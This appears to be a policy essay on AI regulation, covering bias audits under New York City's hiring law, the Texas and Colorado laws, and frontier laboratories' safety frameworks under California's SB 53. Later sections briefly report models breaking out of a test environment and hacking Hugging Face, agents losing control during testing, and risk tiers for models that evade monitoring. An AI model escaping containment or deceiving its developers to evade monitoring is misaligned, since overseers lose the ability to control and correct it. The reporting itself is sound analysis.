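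A small interview study can't show how common either problem is, or whether the law has made things better. Developers might know little about the GDPR and still collect less data than they did in 2017, because a manager afraid of fines told them to. To find out, researchers would have to record what data the same products collected before and after the law took effect.

The law's most lasting effect may be the privacy officers themselves, who could eventually affect practice as the equal-employment offices Edelman studied did. In *Industry Unbound*, Waldman asks whether privacy staff can change a company's culture or mainly make its promises look credible. One sign of real influence would be former privacy officers running product teams, where they could decide what data a product collects.

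## Companies that deploy AI under audit duties and safe harbours

Employers that screen job applicants with AI mostly rent the software from a supplier. AI laws call these employers deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system on others. American lawmakers have tried two ways of getting deployers to check these systems. New York City requires employers to have their hiring tools audited for bias and to publish the results. Texas offers a safe harbour, a legal rule that lowers or removes liability for those who follow a named process. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that combined duties with a safe harbour, but replaced it before it took effect.

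### What New York City requires of employers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion. Since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess.

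Auditors mainly calculate the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. They calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law doesn't require them to test for bias by age or disability.

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating it. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the published figure could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a case. An employer that publishes a bad audit gets no protection, unlike a polluter that reports itself to the EPA.

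Companies that stay silent face modest fines. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. At one violation a day, using an unaudited tool for 30 days would cost at most $44,000.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If an employer bases 40% of its decision on a software score and 30% each on an interview and a work test, it needs an audit, but a second employer using the same software needs none if it weights all three equally. A recruiter at the second company may still give the score far more weight than the policy allows, but an outsider would see only the policy,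 so the company could avoid the law's requirements altogether.

### Why a missing audit proves little

About five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%), according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, so these percentages are not compliance rates. The 18 published audits would mean 18% compliance with the duty to publish if 100 employers used such a tool, but 90% if only 20 did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an investigator finds no evidence that an employer complied but can't tell whether it had to.

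When an employer has no notice on its website, job seekers can't tell why. The employer may use no hiring software, or may have correctly concluded that the law doesn't cover its software. It may have emailed the notice to candidates, which the law allows. But it may also never have heard of the law, or be using a covered tool while it looks for an auditor. Some employers may have paid for an audit and then withheld the results to reduce their legal risk.

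This makes internalisation harder to study here than in hospitals. The researchers in Ontario at least knew which hospitals performed surgery.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every audit published under the law. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

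In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. In the smaller set that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit reports many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to count an audit in the 53%. The results in both sets may also be better than those of hiring tools in general, since employers with poor results had reason not to publish them.

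Missing data make even the published ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose the earlier example had 50 applicants of unstated sex in addition to the 100 men and 100 women. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If all 50 were women whom the tool selected, women would have a higher selection rate than men. Gerchick and colleagues did this kind of calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that these applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed that the applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

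The rules also allow an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company could publish an audit containing little or no data on its own applicants. Where too little real data exists, the auditor may use test data. About one in six reports used test data, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so such an audit gives almost no evidence of how the tool treats people. The employer can meet the duty to commission and publish an audit while learning nothing about its tool, which is an extreme form of means-ends decoupling.

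According to Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules largely leave the auditor to work out how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who do these audits. In Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the interviews, auditors struggled to get the data they needed and worried that the loose rules would let employers choose whatever made them look good. Groves and colleagues also found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of which tools the rules cover.

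Employers show little sign of going beyond what the law requires. Nearly all the audits reported results only for the groups named in the law, although an employer that wanted to know whether its tool was fair would presumably also test it for bias by age and disability. Some employers may have done so privately, since publishing extra results would add to their legal risk.

### How the city enforced the law

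Applicants can't see how heavily an employer weighs a score, so someone with the power to ask has to check. New York City gave this job to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the department's enforcement ineffective.

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's helpline about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

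The department had also reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Researchers had originally identified all 32 from their published audits, so the review left out companies that had published nothing. Any of those that used covered tools would have been the clearest offenders.

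The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly and ask for demonstrations of the tools, but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about or to fully investigate those the Comptroller's staff had found. Wright and colleagues had written that the law did not let the department start its own investigations, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it did. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account of the main findings agrees with theirs.

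The New York evidence thus mainly shows how employers respond to a requirement with little pressure behind it. They had almost no reason to expect an inspection, unlike the closely watched factories that kept their promises to the EPA, so their poor record doesn't show how they would respond to a regulator that inspected them.

Fear of enforcement could also lead employers to focus on their own legal risk. DLA Piper advises companies to consider having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings confidential, and to document their efforts to comply. This is sensible legal advice, but the lawyers might confirm that an audit meets the rules without anyone checking whether the tool rejects good candidates. Some companies similarly assessed privacy risks to themselves instead of to their users.

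### The safe harbour in Texas

The framework that Texas names is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency, published in 2023 as voluntary guidance. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company assigns responsibility for AI risks, works out where a system will be used and whom it might harm, tests for those harms, and then decides which to deal with first. A later document, the Generative AI Profile, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. Like ISO 9001, the framework describes how to manage a process but doesn't set a required level of performance for the product.

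The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, protects a company from liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback from others, through testing, or by following a state agency's guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the company "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. A company that finds a violation by testing its system therefore doesn't need to follow any framework to be protected.

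The EPA's Audit Policy also requires a polluter to report and correct the violation, but the Texas defence mentions only discovery. Separately, the state's attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and can't sue if the company uses that time to fix the problem, document the fix and change its internal policies where necessary. Otherwise, penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have fixed to $200,000 for one it could not, with further daily fines if the violation continues.

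The protection is generous, but most deployers have little need for it. The Act bans only developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. If a hiring tool rejects twice as many women as men and nobody intended this, the employer has probably not broken the Act, though it may have broken federal law. The Act also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not they follow a framework, unless the state shows otherwise.

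Krawiec's warning about cosmetic compliance applies to the phrase "substantially complies", because a court could accept written policies alone as enough. That would be a case of legal endogeneity. But a safe harbour can lead to widespread paper programmes only if companies want its protection, and the Texas Act gives them little reason to want it. Customers who ask suppliers whether they follow NIST's framework may have more influence.

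### How Colorado replaced its law before using it

Colorado's 2024 law would have been a better test. It required deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments, which are written studies of whom a system might harm. It also gave a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation while following NIST's framework or an equivalent. The defence would have mattered because the law, unlike the Texas Act, covered unintentional discrimination.

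None of this took effect. Lawmakers postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, and the law then faced a challenge in federal court. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that Colorado's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer while a replacement was pending. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026 and that its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, called the old law "pretty aggressive".

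The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the starting date. As Morrison Foerster (2026) explain, the new law drops the old law's risk programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. It also removes the defence for following a framework, and states that complying with the new law is no defence under any other law.

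The remaining duties are mostly to individuals. A deployer must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain the tool's role within 30 days and let them correct wrong data. It must also offer "meaningful human review", though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the original evidence, and must not simply default to the tool's output.

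The last condition concerns what the reviewer does, which few of the other duties in these laws cover. Compliance will be hard to check, because if reviewers uphold 99% of a tool's decisions, they may be approving them without thought, or the tool may usually be right. A regulator could learn more by testing whether reviewers catch errors planted in a few cases. The words "commercially reasonable" also give a company grounds to drop the review when it becomes expensive, which is when a commitment to it would matter most.

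California's new rules start on the same day and also have a coverage problem. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only where a business uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A business can therefore avoid them by having a person review each decision, provided that person understands the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. The exemption will improve decisions if reviewers do all this, but a business whose reviewers only click "approve" will have avoided the rules without meeting the exemption's conditions in practice.

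Enforcement in Colorado may be light at first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the law would need less than half of one employee's time. In a letter accompanying its draft rules, the department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that this promise doesn't bind the department and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date companies must comply.

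### Impact assessments and the staff who would do them

When Colorado removed impact assessments, it also removed a chance to see what companies would do with them. Any law requiring these assessments gives companies a good deal of discretion, because only the company knows enough about its system to assess it. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) predicted that companies would use that discretion to avoid liability and protect profits, which would make it hard, at least in the short term, to get them to consider harms early and change their designs. But an assessment also records what the company considered and tested, and lawmakers can learn from that record even if the company changed nothing. Selbst thought that assessments might eventually help change the industry's culture.

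Selbst's argument draws on research into other kinds of regulation, not on a study of companies carrying out these assessments. Colorado's replacement law retains a little of the second benefit, since deployers must keep records for three years. But the records only have to show that the company complied, so they may not reveal which harms it considered or why it chose one design over another.

Some companies employ responsible-AI staff to raise such questions. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with people doing this work at companies that develop or use AI. Companies often acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and individuals did much of the work on top of their ordinary jobs. It was unclear who was responsible for it, and companies rewarded other things.

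Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap between policy and practice in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a study of technology workers who were supposed to bring ethics into product development. The workers struggled to get ethics treated as a priority in companies organised around launching products. Managers judged success by numbers, but harms that a company has avoided are difficult to count. Workers who raised a problem took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. On this evidence, whether companies heeded advice that would delay a launch depended heavily on how persistent the person giving it was.

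Frequent reorganisations made matters worse by breaking up the relationships the workers relied on. This may explain why ethics staff have not always had the effect of the budget agency's recruits, who stayed long enough to gain influence. An ethics specialist who has to win over a new product manager every few months is less likely to gain influence, however sincere they are.

Both studies rely on what these employees said about their own position, and a product manager might remember the same disputes differently. They also predate most of the current laws and mainly describe companies that build technology. A retailer that rents a hiring tool may have nobody in a comparable job, in which case the work will probably fall to its lawyers, its personnel department or the software supplier.

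### The same employers a year later

Very few of these studies follow the same deployer over time. Wright and colleagues searched employers' websites in a single period, and the studies of ethics staff did not return to the same companies to see whether the staff had gained influence.

Gerchick and colleagues came closest to a follow-up when they looked for 2024 versions of the 25 audit reports they had found for 2023, and found only 13. The 12 missing reports are not necessarily breaches, because some of those employers may have stopped using the tool, changed how they weighed its score, or posted the new report somewhere hard to find. Still, if annual audits had become routine, more of the 2024 reports should have been easy to find.

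Nearly all the reports that continued used the same auditor and the same type of data as the year before, and some appeared to reuse data from the same period. An audit that reuses last year's data can't show whether the tool has since become less fair. Some employers and auditors also replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, which made changes harder for outsiders to trace.

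Better evidence would come from following a few employers after an unfavourable audit to see whether they changed the tool, dropped it, or changed how much weight they gave it so that the law no longer applied. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the state has brought and how many companies failed to correct violations in time. Those figures will not show whether anyone at the companies has begun to question the software's recommendations.

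## AI laboratories' safety frameworks before and after they became law

The companies that build the most capable AI models began writing safety frameworks before any law required them to. These are published policies on how a developer assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's employers had to start a process that many of them might never have chosen, but AI laboratories already had theirs. Their case therefore shows what can happen to a voluntary practice once it becomes a legal requirement.

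### Voluntary frameworks and the Seoul promises

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had first proposed policies of this kind. The policy consisted of what Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls "if-then" commitments. If a model turned out to have a particular dangerous capability, such as helping people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, Anthropic would put certain safeguards in place or pause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google's Frontier Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework share this basic structure.

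At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American AI companies promised governments that they would maintain safety frameworks and follow them. The promise added outside pressure but carried no penalty for breaking it. xAI published its first full framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had set itself. In it, the company promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

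Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on these policies and has an interest in finding breaches. But xAI had published a number, so anyone could compare it with the test result. If the company had promised only to take honesty into account, the result would not have required an explanation.

Anthropic revised its own policy several times before any law applied to it. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025 it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the requirements of its main security standard, because it judged that the risks at that level did not justify the protection.

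Changes like these can be a sign that people are using a policy, since nobody needs to correct a rule that everyone ignores. But they also reduced what Anthropic had to do, and an outsider who reads only the changelog can't easily tell whether Anthropic made them because of what it learned from using the policy or to lighten its obligations.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) acknowledges that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but finds that not all of them reported enough. Legislators took over a structure that companies had designed, much as they did with privacy assessments.

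The main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or begun to, and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each of them must:

- publish a framework, put it into practice and comply with it
- review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days
- summarise, when releasing a model, the risk assessments it made under the framework and their results
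- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell the relevant authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
- send the state regular, confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it uses outside assessors. It addresses catastrophic risks, which the law defines as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

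The law also protects employees who report dangers and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Violations include a developer's failure to comply with its own framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to a staff analysis for the California Legislature.

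The European Union took a similar approach in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but the code offers companies a way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories accept obligations much like those in SB 53, including publishing a framework and following it.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence because they have most of the technical knowledge, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Some people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports.

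### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their safety commitments but lets them decide how much to commit to. Suppose one developer commits to a month of outside testing before every release, while another says it will seek outside advice where appropriate. Both then release a model after a week of internal tests. The first may owe up to $1 million, while the second has probably complied. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the first developer to adopt the second's vaguer wording.

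The EPA's Audit Policy rewards polluters for looking harder for their own violations, but SB 53 offers no comparable reward for adopting a stricter framework.

The fine probably matters less than this example suggests. Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, or more than $1 million every half hour. A $1 million fine would therefore do little to deter a breach, but it also gives a company little reason to weaken its promises. A breach would probably hurt the company more through a lawsuit, the disclosure of internal documents and bad publicity. A specific promise increases all three risks, because outsiders can more easily show that the company broke it.

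Some pressures, however, discourage companies from weakening their frameworks. A framework has to address all ten subjects, and customers, employees and governments may compare it with competitors' frameworks. A company that weakens its framework must publish a justification, although this can be as short as a paragraph.

There is also a case for giving companies this freedom. Dean Ball, a policy researcher whom Gallagher quotes, argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Anthropic's changelog gives this argument some support, since the company repeatedly found its own detailed rules out of date. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but doesn't think companies should either. In American financial reporting, an expert body overseen by a federal regulator sets the accounting rules, but no such body exists yet for AI.

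### Two documents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework setting out how it meets its legal duties on severe risks. The company said it would use this document for SB 53 and other regulation. Its separate Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law.

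Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic said the framework covers how the company approaches safeguards, protects its models and responds to incidents. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company can explain its approach without committing to any particular measure.

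OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. The new document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary that the European code requires.

The new document sets out three tiers of risk each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. At the second tier for loss of control, a model does long and complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests. At the third, it outperforms the best experts in most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI called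 most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It also included harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not name, but called its approach to that risk exploratory too and set no detailed tiers for it.

Companies have reasonable grounds for writing two documents. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths and dollars of damage, whereas Anthropic's voluntary policy uses the term for threats to human existence or to the stability of the world. The legal definitions also depend on how much computing power was used to train a model, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not. A company may also set more ambitious goals if missing them is not against the law.

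The same separation allows a company to withdraw an ambitious promise without changing the document that legally binds the company. But the law still partly covers voluntary policies, because the ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic, for example, may drop a voluntary safeguard, but it may not then claim that the safeguard is still in place.

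This arrangement also makes compliance less informative to outsiders. In most of the earlier cases, people did less than the formal policy required. Here, a company may have a modest legal document and a stricter voluntary policy. An auditor who confirmed that the company consistently followed the legal document would learn little about how it treats risk. Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass such an audit because its compliance framework is easy to follow.

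### Disputed releases at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, before publishing a separate legal document. It was the first model the company classified as having high cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that, under the Preparedness Framework, this classification required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

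OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported that the company denied breaking California's law. Outside commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz judged the wording unambiguous.

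OpenAI's interpretation creates a practical problem even if it is correct. If a safeguard applies only once a company has shown that its model has a certain ability, and the company can't measure that ability well, it can avoid the safeguard by measuring poorly. No independent body could settle the rule's meaning before the model went on sale.

Google had a similar dispute the same month. Its framework calls for a new risk evaluation when an update brings meaningful new capabilities. An updated version of its Deep Think system scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson said the existing evaluation applied because the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the update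 had been running on this newer model, but does not report any confirmation from Google.

The most direct test of a legal framework came in September, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had committed in its Frontier Governance Framework to assess its models against the risk tiers, but it did not publish a tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The accusation has some basis in the statute, which requires developers to summarise the results of assessments made under their framework.

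OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it had complied. It pointed to the evaluations it had published under the Preparedness Framework and said the newer document showed how its practices matched legal requirements. No court has ruled on this argument, but one might accept it if the older evaluations covered substantially the same risks.

For cyberattacks, a reader could largely work out the missing tier. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, because the model could carry out advanced attacks on its own. That description closely resembles the third tier in the legal document. The missing tier is harder to defend for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk, according to the Midas Project, and so has no equivalent tier.

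### Ceremony or a translation of working practice

OpenAI's legal document can be read as ceremonial conformity. The company may have written the tiers because regulators expected something of the kind, while its engineers kept using the Preparedness Framework. This would explain why the tiers are missing from the published report. If the people preparing a release had been using them to make decisions, they could have included them in very little time.

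The document may instead translate a working system into the terms of the law, much as a factory might draw up a table for the fire inspector but run its safety programme from a different manual. OpenAI described the document in roughly this way, and the Preparedness Framework had some practical force. The company gave its flagship model its highest cyber rating, even though this was unlikely to help sell the model. Its delayed releases, discussed in the next section, are further evidence.

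The reading that lawyers translated existing practice into legal terms fits OpenAI's cyber tiers well but its loss-of-control tiers badly. OpenAI already had a method for cyber risk. For most of the loss-of-control category, it had only tiers it called exploratory, so there may have been little working practice to translate. A company can therefore work seriously on one risk while its written commitments on another are mostly ceremonial.

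An investigator would need internal records from before each release to tell which reading is right. The records would show whether anyone privately assigned a loss-of-control tier, who saw it, and whether it changed the decision to release. OpenAI would have failed to apply part of its framework if nobody had assigned tiers, whereas assigning them without publishing them would have been poor disclosure.

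### Anthropic's retreat from unilateral commitments

Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. In February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this promise with two sets of measures. Anthropic would carry out the first set regardless of what its competitors did. The second, more demanding set became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

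Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit if all acted together, but anyone who acts alone bears the burden without securing the benefit. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, made the same point to TIME, saying that competitors were "blazing ahead".

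Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it had such a model, or soon would, and had clear evidence that no competitor was close, it would wait until it either had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained or no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make that argument, it would wait until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

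Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with one careless competitor, which is also when it would lose most by pausing. The policy allows pausing in other circumstances but leaves that decision to the company.

The argument is reasonable up to a point, because one company's pause might do little for overall safety if others took its place, but it assumes that competitors would not pause too and that governments would not respond. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It gave up the commitment before having to choose between honouring it and keeping up with competitors, so nobody can know which it would have chosen.

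Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason: the old rules put the company under heavy "pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic might have to slow down at great commercial cost, so everyone had a reason to conclude that none had. Karnofsky did not believe this had led the company to make unreasonable judgements.

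This suggests that people inside Anthropic took the commitment seriously, since they would have no reason to worry about triggering a rule they intended to ignore. But the pressure was on the measurements that would trigger the rule rather than on the company's conduct. Ontario's hospitals faced a milder version of this pressure when they had to report their own use of the surgical checklist.

The retreat came less than two months after SB 53 took effect. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it had argued that the law would stop developers from abandoning commitments "quietly" as models improved or competition grew. The retreat did not strictly contradict this, because Anthropic had been referring to transparency practices and it published the new policy with its reasons. But its most demanding commitment was in the voluntary document, so SB 53 gave the public no added protection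 against losing it.

The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, set public safety goals and report when it misses them. About once a year, outsiders will check whether it has followed its main procedures. Their review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", much like the audits of ISO 9001 firms and chemical companies. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and at least 200 of them receive the full risk reports. They could catch a misleading report sooner than any regulator if they feel free to object.

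Other companies have also become more cautious about promising to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, but only if competitors in several countries agree to the same verifiable terms, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). No company has offered to slow or pause before the others do. The toy factories in Guangdong faced a comparable problem until many buyers began to require the same certificate. SB 53 covers all the large developers, but each writes its own framework, so the law doesn't require any of them to match the strictest one.

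### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, asks outside experts to grade AI companies' safety practices. The table compares the grades in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December 2025, with those of July 2026. The framework grades measure how well each company's published policies address risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance.

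| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Framework, December 2025 | Framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C− |
| xAI | D | F | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |

The reviewers concluded in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Anthropic's framework grade nevertheless rose over the same period, probably because the reviewers were grading several things at once, and a framework can improve in other respects while promising less. They credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to outside audits, but urged it to restore the pledge.

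Small score changes between editions mean little. OpenAI's overall score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, but this lowered its grade from C+ to C. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators on current harms, and the panel went from eight reviewers to seven. Reviewers also decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within a category.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, a French company first included in 2026 and given an F, objected that the method penalises developers who publish their models for others to adapt. These leanings may lower the grades, but they matter less to the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies.

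The greater limitation for studying internalisation is that the index relies mainly on public documents and a company survey, which only five of the nine companies answered in 2026. The institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful, can't easily separate poor disclosure from poor practice, and may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to observe. The index is therefore better evidence of what companies have promised than of how their staff behave when a launch date is close.

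### Enforcement up to December 2026

California's first major case arose after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta said the office was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

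California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) gives the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and does not mention SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing and misled the public about safety. It seeks damages and an order to stop the risky activities. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it takes misalignment seriously.

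Older laws may suit such a case better than the new one. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A hack that hurt nobody might therefore not have to be reported. Lawmakers narrowed some of these categories before passing the bill. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

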